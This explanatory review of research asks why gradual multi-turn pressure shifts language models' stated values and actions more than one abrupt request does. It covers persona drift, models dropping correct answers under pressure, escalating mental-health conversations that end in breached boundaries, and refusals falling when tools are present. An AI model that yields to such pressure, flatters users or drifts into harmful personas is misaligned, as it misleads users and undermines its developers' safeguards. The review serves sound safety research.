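# Why gradual conversational pressure moves a language model's values more than an abrupt request

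## How a conversation can change what a model says

A large language model writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. Their developers train them to decline dangerous requests and keep to certain values, such as honesty, but this training works better in some conversations than in others. A model that refuses a blunt demand or disagrees with a blunt claim will sometimes comply or agree when a user works up to the same point in small steps, and this gradual approach is often more effective than a direct one.

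A *turn* is one message from the user or one reply from the model, so a question and its answer make two turns. *Gradual pressure* is a series of turns in which each user message asks for or asserts slightly more than the last. An *abrupt request* is a single message that asks for or asserts the same thing as the final user message in such a series, but with no lead-up.

### What the model reads before it replies

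A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input into output. They stay fixed while people use the model, so arguing with a chatbot does not change them. A company may later train a new version on old conversations.

The *context*, meaning all the text that the model reads before it writes its next reply, does change during a conversation. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, separate from the text on which the company trained the model. At the start of a conversation the context holds little more than the user's first message. Each later question and reply is added to it, so the model also reads its own earlier answers. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's software sends the full history again with every message, unless the developer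 uses a trial feature that stores it. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same resending, and a newer interface that handles it automatically.

The model keeps no separate record of what it said earlier in the conversation. Its previous replies are text in the context like any other, and the model may not have written them, since both companies let developers insert replies. Researchers can therefore give a model a history of concessions it never made and observe how it responds.

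In a very long conversation, the model may no longer read everything the user can still see. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ChatGPT shortens a history that has grown too long, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. Anthropic offers developers a feature that replaces early turns with a summary. The model's weights still stay the same, so any shift in its answers within a conversation has to come from the text it is given or from chance. A model asked the same thing twice will often word its answer differently and sometimes give a different one.

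*In-context learning* is a change in a model's behaviour caused by text in its context, with no change to its weights. For example, if a prompt lists three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word alone, the model will usually supply the French without being asked to translate. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) offers one idea of how this can work. For the type of network block they analysed, reading a prompt together with its context is mathematically equivalent to reading the prompt alone after a simple adjustment to some of the weights. On that analysis, a context acts rather like a brief retraining that lasts only as long as the text does, though the researchers claim only that this may help explain in-context learning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) develops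 a more abstract account, which describes the model as assigning probabilities to several possible readings of its situation and updating them with each new piece of text.

### What developers put in place beforehand

The *system prompt* is the developer's set of instructions at the start of the context. A recipe website might use it to tell the model to discuss only food and give quantities in grams. Users usually cannot see it. Some recent Claude models also accept new system instructions partway through a conversation, with the same authority as those at the start. OpenAI ranks instructions by source, with its own rules first, then the developer's, then the user's. The model's own replies have no authority in this ranking.

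*Refusal training* teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's email. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three methods: giving the model good refusals to imitate, adding written reasoning that justifies each decision, and training the model to favour better replies over worse ones. The training examples are often simple. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes 5,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal, and 4,700 harmless prompts, each paired with a helpful reply so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a project on refusals that draw on psychology, used 7,019 examples, each with one user prompt, a passage of reasoning and one response, and no system prompt. These are research datasets, and large companies' datasets may differ.

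*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model first learns to predict text of every kind, which lets it play many characters, and that later training teaches it to play one in particular, the helpful and harmless *assistant persona*. The model plays this persona by default but can play a pirate if a user asks. The persona affects the model's manners and, according to *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), the values, beliefs and ethics it appears to have. *Persona drift* is movement away from the assistant persona during a conversation. It can happen without any change of moral position, for instance when a model slides into a mystical tone.

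### Content, opinion and action

People often run together three different results of a long conversation.

The model may produce content that it would have refused at the start of the conversation, such as a convincing scam email. This is usually called a *jailbreak*. It shows only that the model failed to refuse, perhaps because the harmful purpose was hard to recognise across several innocent-looking messages. If the user then asks whether scams are wrong, the model may well say that they are.

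The model may instead state a different opinion, for example that scams are acceptable when the victims are rich. This counts only if the statement is the model's own answer to a sincere question. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's published description of the character it wants its models to have, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides understand are not the speaker's own view. A persuasive essay defending scams, written on request, is performative, so it counts as a change in content however strongly it is worded.

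The model may also act on a different opinion, which matters more as models book travel, send messages and run errands with software tools. To reveal the model's position, the action has to involve a choice, because simply carrying out an order shows little beyond a willingness to obey. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this by giving a model a task and several tools, where picking one tool implies a stance. The paper's example is the difference between voicing support for veganism and choosing a vegan restaurant. A second model judges which position the choice reflects, so any mistakes it makes affect the score.

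Economists have long separated what people say they prefer from what they choose, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet first chose between pairs of values in the abstract and then between actions in concrete dilemmas. The correlation between the two resulting rankings of values, which would be 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth in the abstract choices and first in the dilemmas. Their choices of action also varied less across settings than their stated priorities did across wordings.

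A model's stated opinions and its actions can also shift by different amounts during a conversation. Geng and colleagues had models debate one another for ten rounds and compared their answers before and after. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its actions in 40.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed them in 24.9% and 40.0%, respectively. Measuring only stated opinions would therefore make GPT-5 look twice as changeable as Claude Sonnet 4, even though their actions changed at nearly the same rate.

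*Value shift*, then, is a change, within one conversation, in the moral or political positions that a model states or acts on, compared with its answers in a fresh conversation. Producing forbidden content does not qualify by itself, though it is often easier to count than changed opinions or actions. This distinction is harder to maintain in practice. In the debate test, half of the questions were moral dilemmas, and the other half were safety queries, which were requests that one model had accepted and the other had refused. The headline percentages therefore combine positions on ethics with positions on what a model should refuse.

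The baseline deserves some care too. Geng and colleagues write the shift as

p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

where x is the question, y the answer, ∅ an empty context and c the accumulated one. The p stands for probability: what shifts is the spread of answers a model would give if someone asked many times, so one surprising reply proves little. They also ask for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and count movement against the starting position as positive. A model that goes from 20 to 45 scores +25, and one that goes from 80 to 60 scores +20. Chance inflates a score like this somewhat, because an answer that came out extreme by luck will tend to be milder the next time, whatever happened in between. A good test therefore also asks the question twice in fresh conversations and checks how much the answer moves with no pressure at all.

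Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a model's statements and actions are not conclusive evidence of what happens inside it. To look inside, researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property, such as harmfulness, from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing each word).

### Lying to a friend

Suppose a company runs an advice app whose system prompt tells the model to be frank and not to encourage deceit. A user opens a new conversation and asks the model to agree that lying to a friend is fine whenever you think it is for the friend's own good. The model disagrees. It grants that there are hard cases but says a friend is normally owed the truth.

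Another user reaches the same point in six turns. She first says she told a friend she loved a scarf he gave her, though she finds it hideous, and asks whether that was so bad. The model replies that it was a small kindness. She then says she is planning a surprise party for him and has invented a work dinner to keep his Saturday evening free. The model calls this harmless because he will be delighted when he finds out. In her third message she concludes that it is fine to lie to a friend whenever you judge the lie to be for the friend's own good, and the model agrees when she asks it to.

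The last request is identical in both conversations, and the arguments leading up to it are weak. The lie about the scarf does the friend almost no harm. The lie about the dinner ends on Saturday, and he would approve of it afterwards. The general claim is not limited to lies like these, and would cover hiding a partner's affair from him for years. A model could accept both small lies and reject the general claim without contradicting itself.

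The value shift comes at the sixth turn, where the model's answer differs from the one the first user got. The reply about the scarf is probably not a shift, because many models would excuse that white lie in a fresh conversation. Claude's constitution says Claude should not tell even a white lie about a disliked gift, but this rule covers Claude's own assertions and leaves open what it should say about other people's. To confirm where the shift occurs, a researcher would put each of the three questions to the model on its own, several times.

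The sixth turn also changes only the model's stated opinion. If the user had asked for a script for the work-dinner story, the change would have been in content. If the model had access to her messages and she asked it to sort out Saturday with her friend without saying how, inventing an excuse would be a change in action, provided that the model would have found an honest way in a fresh conversation.

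A shift is not necessarily a mistake, since people change their minds in conversation for good reasons. A user could also offer a stronger argument than the examples of the scarf and the party. This case is awkward for developers because the model shifted after so little argument. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's specification says that the model should not let lower-ranking text, including its own earlier replies, influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles. By that standard, the two small concessions should not have affected how the model read the developer's instruction against deceit.

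### Four explanations

There are four possible explanations for the sixth turn, and more than one could be true. On the *persona account*, the model infers from the conversation that it has a new character to play, here an easygoing confidant who sees no harm in a fib. On the *dilution account*, the system prompt loses influence as the context grows, so the instruction to be frank has less effect with each turn. On the *training-gap account*, the model learned to refuse from isolated requests, and what it learned does not carry over to long conversations. On the *consistency account*, the model's earlier concessions make further ones more likely, so after excusing the scarf and the party it goes on to excuse the rest.

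## How strong the evidence is that gradual pressure works better

Testing whether gradual pressure works better requires two conversations that end at the same point, one gradual and one abrupt. If the model gives way more often in the gradual one, the lead-up had an effect, and researchers can then investigate which part of it mattered. The most striking numbers come from a different test, which compares a long conversation with no conversation at all.

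### Long conversations do move models

Geng and colleagues, who ran the ten-round debates, also tested one-sided persuasion, in which one model argued for a position over ten rounds (a round is one message from each side). They measured the other model's shift as they had in the debates. They ran 30 safety queries and 30 moral dilemmas three times each for every pair of models. The dilemmas were based on 39 principles from Michael Sandel's book *Justice*. The persuading model could use only one technique: supplying facts, appealing to values, appealing to social norms, encouraging empathy, or citing the support of high-status people.

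Facts were the most effective technique on GPT-5, which changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases, compared with 54.7% in the debates. The least effective technique changed its position in 60.8% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its position in 15.1% to 29.3% of cases, depending on the technique. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model changed after ten rounds of facts and, in a separate experiment, after reading political texts.

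| Model | Facts: stated position | Facts: actions | Reading: stated position | Reading: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7 | 43.3 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.2 | 37.8 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 37.8 | 25.0 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |

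Some of GPT-5's changes were probably from accepting a query to refusing it, which is not what people have in mind when they worry about a model being worn down. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused the safety queries, and Geng and colleagues report that its refusals made it more likely to persuade the other model that a query was harmful.

The action figures are also odd because they hardly depend on the technique. They run from 40.0% to 43.9% for GPT-5 and from 36.7% to 43.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, and a significance test found no effect of technique (p = 0.98, so chance easily accounts for the differences). The results would look much like this if tool choices varied a good deal from run to run, and the main results don't report how often a model changes its choice with no conversation in between. But the action shifts grew substantially as the conversations lengthened from two rounds to ten, which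 random variation would not produce.

Stated opinions, by contrast, shifted in the early rounds and then levelled off, so any explanation of gradual pressure has to account for most of this shift happening near the start. The length of the conversation does seem to affect what a model does, though each extra round also brought another argument.

The paper's main experiments don't include a test where a model gets all ten rounds of argument in one message, so the 72.7% figure doesn't show whether the gradual steps matter. GPT-5 might have changed its mind just as often after reading the whole case at once.

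### Reading with nobody pressing

In the reading experiment, models answered 51 political survey questions, on topics such as gun control and abortion, before and after reading up to 80,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text). Half of the material leaned conservative and half progressive. The models' stated opinions moved towards the politics of whatever they had read, even though nobody was arguing with them, which matters for the persona account. With conservative texts, the shift generally grew as the reading went from 5,000 to 20,000 to 80,000 tokens. With progressive texts, it came early or not at all. Conservative texts also moved the models further. Geng and colleagues suggest this is probably because the models started out fairly progressive and had more room to move in a conservative direction.

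They then tested whether the shifts came from the sentences most relevant to each survey question. For each question, they replaced the 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences closest to it in meaning with a placeholder and ran the test again on Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. With conservative texts, Grok 4 shifted on 90.0% of questions both when it read the full text and when the 200 most relevant sentences were replaced. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no clear pattern. The researchers concluded that the broad framing of a text moves a model more than its specific information does.

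The reverse test, which gave the models only the most relevant sentences, makes that conclusion less secure. For Grok 4 with conservative texts, ten sentences alone produced a shift on 76.7% of questions, and fifty produced a shift on 90.0%, as much as the full text. The on-topic sentences were therefore enough to produce the shift, though not necessary for it, as one would expect if a long partisan text repeats the same case many times. The samples are also small. With three texts on each side and ten survey topics, each percentage rests on about thirty answers, so a single changed answer moves it by more than three points.

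### Twenty rounds with a simulated patient

*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested gradual pressure in mental-health conversations. GPT-5.2 played 50 fictional patients talking with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3. The conversations ran for up to 20 rounds, starting with everyday talk and growing more demanding in stages. After each reply, GPT-5.2 also judged whether the model had crossed a line, for example by promising that the patient would definitely be fine or by agreeing to act as a therapist. The conversation ended at the first breach.

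When the patients followed a fixed script, 87.3% of conversations ended in a breach. The rate was 98% for DeepSeek-Chat, 86% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 78% for Grok-3. The first breach came after 9.21 rounds on average. Just over half of the breaches were guarantees that nothing would go wrong. Because the breaches are changes in what the models said, the study is evidence about gradual pressure but only indirect evidence about values.

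The study's only evidence on abrupt requests is an observation from pilot runs. The researchers noticed that models tended to refuse when the patient opened with an extreme request, and that breaches were more likely in slow conversations, usually in the later rounds. They give no counts. Because of this observation, they made every conversation in the main experiment escalate gradually, so the experiment has no abrupt conversations for comparison. The breaches also came late partly because the instructions for writing the patients forbade direct high-risk requests in the early rounds.

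### What else changes when the approach is gradual

Suppose that someone did run both versions and the gradual one won. At least five things besides the gradualness could explain the result.

A user who goes step by step gets more attempts. Imagine a model with a fixed one-in-ten chance of slipping in any reply, whatever came before. The chance of at least one slip in 20 replies is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

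which is almost exactly the rate that Cheng and colleagues observed, with no erosion of any kind. The timing does hint at something more. The imaginary model's first slip, when it happened within the 20 rounds, would come at about round 7 on average, and the real ones came at about round 9. The risk per reply therefore seems to have risen as the conversations went on, though the script was raising the pressure at the same time. A fair comparison would give the abrupt user just as many attempts, each in a fresh conversation.

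A gradual user can also adapt to the model's replies, which someone who sends a single message cannot do. Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of adapting in another condition, where the simulated patient chose each message based on the model's last answer. About the same share of conversations ended in a breach (88%), but the first breach came after 4.64 rounds, roughly half as many as without adapting.

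Gradual pressure may also work better because it involves more text. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, GPT-5's stated opinions shifted in 13.5% of cases after in-depth reading of long documents, but in only 1.7% after web research, which left short excerpts and summaries in the context. A researcher can control for length by padding the abrupt version with irrelevant material until it is as long as the gradual one.

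More steps usually mean more arguments. The user who asked about lying to a friend gave two examples, the scarf and the surprise party, before making her general claim, while the first user gave none. If the model was responding to the examples, it might have agreed just as readily to a single message containing both them and the claim.

Finally, a gradual conversation may end on a milder request than the abrupt one it is compared with. The pilot patients opened with an extreme request, whereas many of the breaches in the main experiment were a sentence or two of reassurance. A model that refuses the extreme request but gives the reassurance may not have changed its values. Geng and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the same question before and after the conversation.

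### The same pressure at once and in steps

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, remove several of these difficulties by standardizing the pressure. They asked seven models exam-style questions in subjects such as law, health and mathematics, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way every time. A scripted user then told the model to switch to a different answer, without giving any reasoning. The messages differed mainly in one clause, which might express plain disagreement, claim expertise or name a textbook. Four people had rated the clauses beforehand for how much pressure they exerted.

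In the gradual version, the user sent up to three messages, from weakest to strongest, and stopped when the model gave in. The abrupt version covered a random quarter of the questions, and the user sent only one message per conversation, trying each of the three strengths in a separate conversation.

Among conversations in which the model had not yet given in, the chance that it would do so was highest at the first push in 55 of 56 combinations of model, type of pressure and whether the user was right. The chance was never higher at the third push than at the first. Some of this is selection, because the questions on which a model yields easily drop out after one message, leaving those on which it is more confident. But the results for single messages also support the pattern, since stronger wording made a concession more likely in only one model, Ministral 14B. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna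 Pro gave in less often to the stronger messages, and the other four showed no clear effect.

Building up to a forceful message therefore seems to have added little beyond the extra attempts. Basta and colleagues do not give an overall concession rate for the single messages, so the size of the difference is unknown. They do give rates for a user who repeated the same flat contradiction up to five times without escalating. When the user was wrong, GPT-6 Luna abandoned a correct answer in 24.7% of these conversations, compared with 4.0% when the user disagreed in steadily stronger terms over three messages. All seven models gave way more often to repetition than to escalation. The two conditions differ in length and wording, so this is not a clean test, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that escalation itself makes models give way.

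Giving way is sometimes the right thing to do, and the same experiment includes users who push a mistaken model towards the correct answer. To separate good judgement from pliability, the researchers compute

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of concessions when the user is right, F is the share when the user is wrong, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A high d′ means that a model yields mainly to people who are right. The two GPT-6 models scored roughly 1.5 to 1.8 and the Ministral models and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed below 0.9, while Llama 3.3 70B conceded in 96 to 100% of conversations regardless of who was right. Nobody can calculate this number for moral dilemmas, which have no answer key. GPT-5's 72.7% could therefore reflect gullibility, open-mindedness or some of each.

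The results for actions are more reassuring than those of Geng and colleagues. In another experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents and were allowed to change an account's email address only for verified users. Five of the seven never broke this rule in 960 conversations each, including Llama 3.3 70B, which had abandoned nearly every correct answer. The difference may be that the support agents had a written rule with a clear condition, whereas a model facing a moral dilemma has to work out its own position. However, every pressured conversation in this experiment escalated, so it doesn't compare gradual pressure with abrupt requests.

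In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) also control for the amount of text. They took 295 cases in which one of three small models could correctly answer a factual question, and had a user push a false answer. The user either spread the pushes over the conversation or put them all in the last message. The researchers replaced the model's intermediate replies with fixed acknowledgements and added filler to make the two versions equally long.

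Spreading the pressure out made Qwen 3.5 4B adopt the false answer more often, by 27.3 percentage points, a difference far too large to be chance. The difference was 9.5 points for Llama 3.2 3B, which could be chance, and −1.2 points for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Even the Qwen result looks shaky beside a smaller check on cases where the models had already given in once. In that check, by an automated count, Qwen gave the false answer in 28 of 45 cases when the pressure was spread out and 29 of 45 when it came all at once. Because the acknowledgements were fixed, no model was reading a concession it had just made, so the experiment provides little evidence about the consistency account.

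### How much the wording matters

The same researchers found that wording can matter about as much as spacing. They wrote twelve new versions of a one-message contradiction and compared them with their standard one. On average, the new versions lowered the rate at which models gave in by 13.2 points for Qwen 3.5 4B, 22.3 for Llama 3.2 3B and 29.0 for the DeepSeek model. For Qwen, individual versions ranged from 22.2 points below the standard wording to 8.3 points above it. These comparisons used only 23 to 37 questions per model, so the figures are rough, but the direction was the same for both people who wrote the new versions.

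If a study's gradual and abrupt conversations use different sentences, as most natural ones would, a 20-point gap between them could come from a single phrase. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem in their spacing test by placing the same pushes at different points in the conversation, and Basta and colleagues avoided it by varying one clause at a time.

The setting of a request can also change how often models refuse it, even without a conversation. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same harmful requests in different settings. The models refused between 72.5% and 99.8% of the time when asked for a written answer, but between 9.6% and 79.4% when given software tools and told to use them. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 94.1% to 9.6%, and it had already dropped to 39.5% when the tools were visible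 but the instructions still asked for prose. If tools become available partway through a conversation, a fall in refusals may therefore be due entirely to the tools rather than the user's gradual approach.

### The demand that never grows

The two most controlled tests share a limitation that matters more than their reliance on factual questions. In both, the user names the wrong answer in the first message and then only becomes more insistent. In the conversation about lying to a friend, the claim itself grows, from one ugly scarf to a rule that would cover hiding a partner's affair. A question with a single correct answer leaves little room for this, since there is no halfway point between two candidates for the capital of Australia, but a moral question has many intermediate positions, and a model can accept one of them under little pressure.

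The simulated patients did increase their requests gradually, but the only abrupt requests available for comparison are the uncounted ones from the pilot runs. None of these studies includes the experiment that would settle the question for values. A researcher would present the scarf, the surprise party and the general claim to a model in one message, present them separately over six turns, and repeat this with many different moral questions and enough fresh attempts at each version.

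## The account that the conversation teaches the model a new persona

A model trained only to predict text will behave like a chatbot if it gets the right document to continue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early method that placed fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. The model gave a helpful answer because that was the most likely continuation. Its weights stayed the same, and the text alone determined which character it played.

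According to the persona account, something similar happens in every conversation with a finished chatbot. The model uses everything in the context as evidence about which character is replying, and writes what that character would say next. In the conversation about lying to a friend, the two fibs and the two replies that excuse them fit an easygoing confidant slightly better than they fit a frank adviser.

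Marks and colleagues argue mostly about training. They ask what sort of character would give the answer in each training example, and they predict that training on it makes the assistant more like that character. Their main case is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow bad habit makes it behave badly in general. A model trained to slip security holes into ordinary code may express a wish to harm people, presumably because people who sabotage code are more often malicious. The broad effect disappears if the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, because writing bad code on request shows nothing worse than obedience. This comparison is a strong argument for the account because the code is essentially the same in both cases but implies different things about its writer. Marks and colleagues are still unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the idea explains,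 and extending it from training to a single conversation is a further step.

### Multiplying the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the account precise enough to test. In its odds form it reads

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

The odds compare a compliant persona, which goes along with whatever the user wants, with the assistant persona. The prior odds are the odds before the conversation starts. Each likelihood ratio (LR) measures how many times as probable a turn is, given the turns before it, in a conversation with the compliant persona as in one with the assistant. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds, a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio below 1 shifts them toward the assistant.

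Suppose the prior odds of the compliant persona are 1 to 999, a probability of 0.1%. Suppose also that a user has a ten-turn conversation, with five messages and five replies, and each turn doubles the odds. After ten doublings the odds are 1,024 to 999, a probability of about 50%. If another user sends a single blunt message that multiplies the prior odds by 4, the odds become 4 to 999, a probability of 0.4%.

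These numbers are invented, but the shape of the curve doesn't depend on them. The probability is 3% after five turns of the gradual conversation, 11% after seven, 51% after ten and, if the conversation continues, 89% after thirteen. Every turn adds the same amount of evidence, but the probability stays low for the first several turns, and then most of the increase comes within a few turns.

### Ten steps or one

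The comparison is unfair to the blunt user, because the gradual conversation contained evidence worth a factor of 1,024 and her message contained evidence worth 4. Under Bayes' rule, a single message with a ratio of 1,024 would have left the model at the same 50%. The order of the evidence doesn't matter either, which gives a separate way to test the account. On this pure version, gradual pressure moves the model more only when it supplies more evidence.

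The model's own replies, however, are evidence that a user can't put in her first message. If she combines her five messages into one, she keeps their joint factor of 32 but loses the other factor of 32, which came from the replies. When the model complies with a small request, its reply counts as evidence for the compliant persona when the next request comes. A large request leads to a refusal, which is typical of the assistant and so counts as evidence against the compliant persona.

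| What the context contains | Odds of the compliant persona | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Five messages and five compliant replies | 1,024 to 999 | 50.6% |
| The five messages rolled into one | 32 to 999 | 3.1% |
| The same, followed by a refusal that halves the odds | 16 to 999 | 1.6% |
| One blunt message | 4 to 999 | 0.4% |

A refusal with a ratio of one eighth after the blunt message would bring the odds down to 1 to 1,998, and the user would be better off starting a new conversation. This could partly explain why models in the experiments by Basta and colleagues were most likely to give way at the first push. By the second push, a model that has held firm once has its own firm reply in its context.

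This is the best candidate for the missing ingredient, but a compliant reply can be strong evidence for the compliant persona only if the assistant is unlikely to give it. To double the odds of the compliant persona, a reply must be twice as likely from that persona as from the assistant, so the assistant must give it no more than half the time. A model that is almost certainly the assistant will then give five such replies in a row in at most about 3% of conversations. In the rest it refuses at least once, which lowers the odds. If the requests are mild enough for the assistant to agree nine times in ten, each agreement can raise the odds by a factor of at most 10/9, and five of them by a factor of only 1.7.

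Suppose a model chooses its replies based on its current beliefs about its character, then interprets those replies using the same beliefs. By a standard result in probability theory, the replies will not, on average over many conversations, change the probability it assigns to the compliant persona. They can push the model steadily in one direction only if it treats them as stronger evidence about its character than they are, for example by reading too much into a small kindness.

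A model could plausibly read too much into its own earlier replies. It learns to read from human writing, in which a person who excuses one lie may well excuse the next. Later training changes what the model says but may not change how it interprets its own words as much. Nobody has established this, though, and the central question for the consistency account is whether a model's own replies carry special weight. Concessions also can't be the only cause, because Qwen 3.5 4B gave way more often to spread-out pressure even with the fixed acknowledgements that Dutta and colleagues used.

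### A direction for being the assistant

The arithmetic represents the persona as a quantity that rises and falls. Lu and colleagues tried to measure a similar quantity inside three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers listed 275 characters, from gamer to oracle to hive, and wrote five system prompts for each that told the model to play that character. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per character. The characters would differ on these questions, such as what to think of people who take credit for others' work. A second model discarded the answers that didn't show the character. The researchers then averaged the activations over each character's remaining answers to get its position in the model's activation space, and did the same for answers in which the model behaved normally.

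They then looked for the directions along which these positions differed most. The main direction, nearly the same in all three models, ran from roles like the bard, the ghost and the leviathan to the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant. The ordinary assistant was close to the extreme on the consultant's side. The *Assistant Axis* is simpler to construct and points in much the same direction. It is the average position of the normal answers minus the average position of the roles that the model played fully.

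Two further checks support the idea that a model holds a repertoire of characters and that the assistant is one of them. The main directions in the version of Gemma that had not yet been trained as a chatbot were nearly identical to those in the chatbot version. When Lu and colleagues pushed chatbots' activations away from the assistant end, the models took up other identities more readily. Qwen, playing a debugger, normally gave its own name when asked, but under the push it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

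### Which conversations move a model along it

To see whether ordinary conversation has the same effect, the researchers had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users. For every pairing of simulated user and tested model, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. In coding and writing, the tested models moved slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical talk, they drifted well outside it, whichever model played the user. The tested models had no system prompt, so the drift can't come from one losing influence.

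A model's position on the axis depended heavily on the kind of message it received. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept it near the assistant end. It moved away when users confided something painful, asked for writing in a particular voice, or pressed it to describe its inner experience. The researchers converted about 15,000 user messages per model into numerical summaries of their meaning. These summaries accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how much its position changed from its previous reply (R² of 0.10).

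That fits poorly with the idea that the odds accumulate. If each turn multiplies the odds by its own ratio, a message should predict how far the model moves, and the model's position should depend on everything that came before. The results look more like a model that sets its position anew in response to each message. But the messages depend on the conversation, as Lu and colleagues point out, so a distressed twelfth message already reflects the eleven turns before it. The change between replies is also harder to predict in principle, because when consecutive messages are similar, the predictable parts of the two positions largely cancel and much of what remains is noise.

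Even if the latest message matters most, a lead-up could still be useful, because some messages only make sense after one. For example, one message that moved models away from the assistant persona began by complaining that the model was "still hedging", which would make no sense as an opening line.

### From drift to harmful answers

Drift along the axis is a change of manner, and a separate experiment tested whether it goes with worse behaviour. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen and the other models 2,750 opening turns, each combining a role with an unrelated question. They then paired each opening with each of 440 harmful questions as the second turn. The further a model was from the assistant end of the axis after the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer to the second, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

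Squaring these figures shows that the axis accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Much of the rest probably depends on which character the model is playing. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its default persona but not which persona it has moved to, so a model could drift a long way without adopting the user's opinion. The experiment also assigned each role in a single turn, so it tested only abrupt changes of character.

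The researchers then prevented the movement, with a method they call *activation capping*. At each chosen layer of the network they applied

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the axis and τ is a minimum. If the position is above τ, the last term is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds back exactly what is missing. They set τ near the typical position of an ordinary assistant reply.

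Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama on 1,100 prompts that assigned a persona to obtain such answers. It did not lower scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum based on results from these same prompts and tests, so the figure probably overstates the effect a little. The result is good evidence that a model's position on the axis affects what it will do. It is weaker evidence about gradual pressure, because the prompts assign the persona all at once.

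The evidence on slow conversations comes from a few replayed conversations. In one, a user grew convinced that he was uncovering a theory of AI consciousness, and mentioned that his family was worried. Qwen answered cautiously at first, drifted down the axis as he pushed back, and ended by calling him "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping and the same user messages, Qwen kept hedging and nudged him towards healthier behaviour. The user had supplied most of the escalation, and keeping the persona in place was enough to stop Qwen following him, as the persona account predicts. But this evidence rests on individual cases, and capping might suppress bad behaviour whatever its cause.

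### How fast examples add up

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* tests the Bayesian formula more directly. In its experiments, models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, could answer only yes or no when asked whether they would say certain statements. The prompt included as many as 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered as a particular persona would. Three of the personas were psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic. Of the other two, one held that morality is empty and the other that life has no meaning.

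The probability of answering in character followed an S-shaped curve as the number of examples grew, slow at first, then steep, then flat near the top. The researchers fitted the formula

log odds = b + γN¹⁻ᵅ

where N is the number of examples, b is the logarithm of the prior odds, γ is the strength of each example, and α is a discount that makes later examples count for less. With α at zero this is the pure updater from the worked example, with b = −6.9 (the logarithm of 1/999) and γ = 0.69 (the logarithm of 2), and the odds pass evens at the tenth step. With α at 0.2 the same model would need about 18 steps, and with α at 0.5 about 99. Averaged over the five personas, the correlation between the formula's predictions and the model's actual probabilities was 0.98, on data that had played no part in the fitting. Llama 3.1 70B followed the same kind of curve and needed only a few examples.

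The formula also has a term for steering, which means adding a persona's direction to the activations, much as Lu and colleagues did with their axis. On the logarithmic scale, the effects of steering and examples add, so steering toward the persona reduces the number of examples needed. A model close to its tipping point may therefore look stable from outside until another example or two tips it over.

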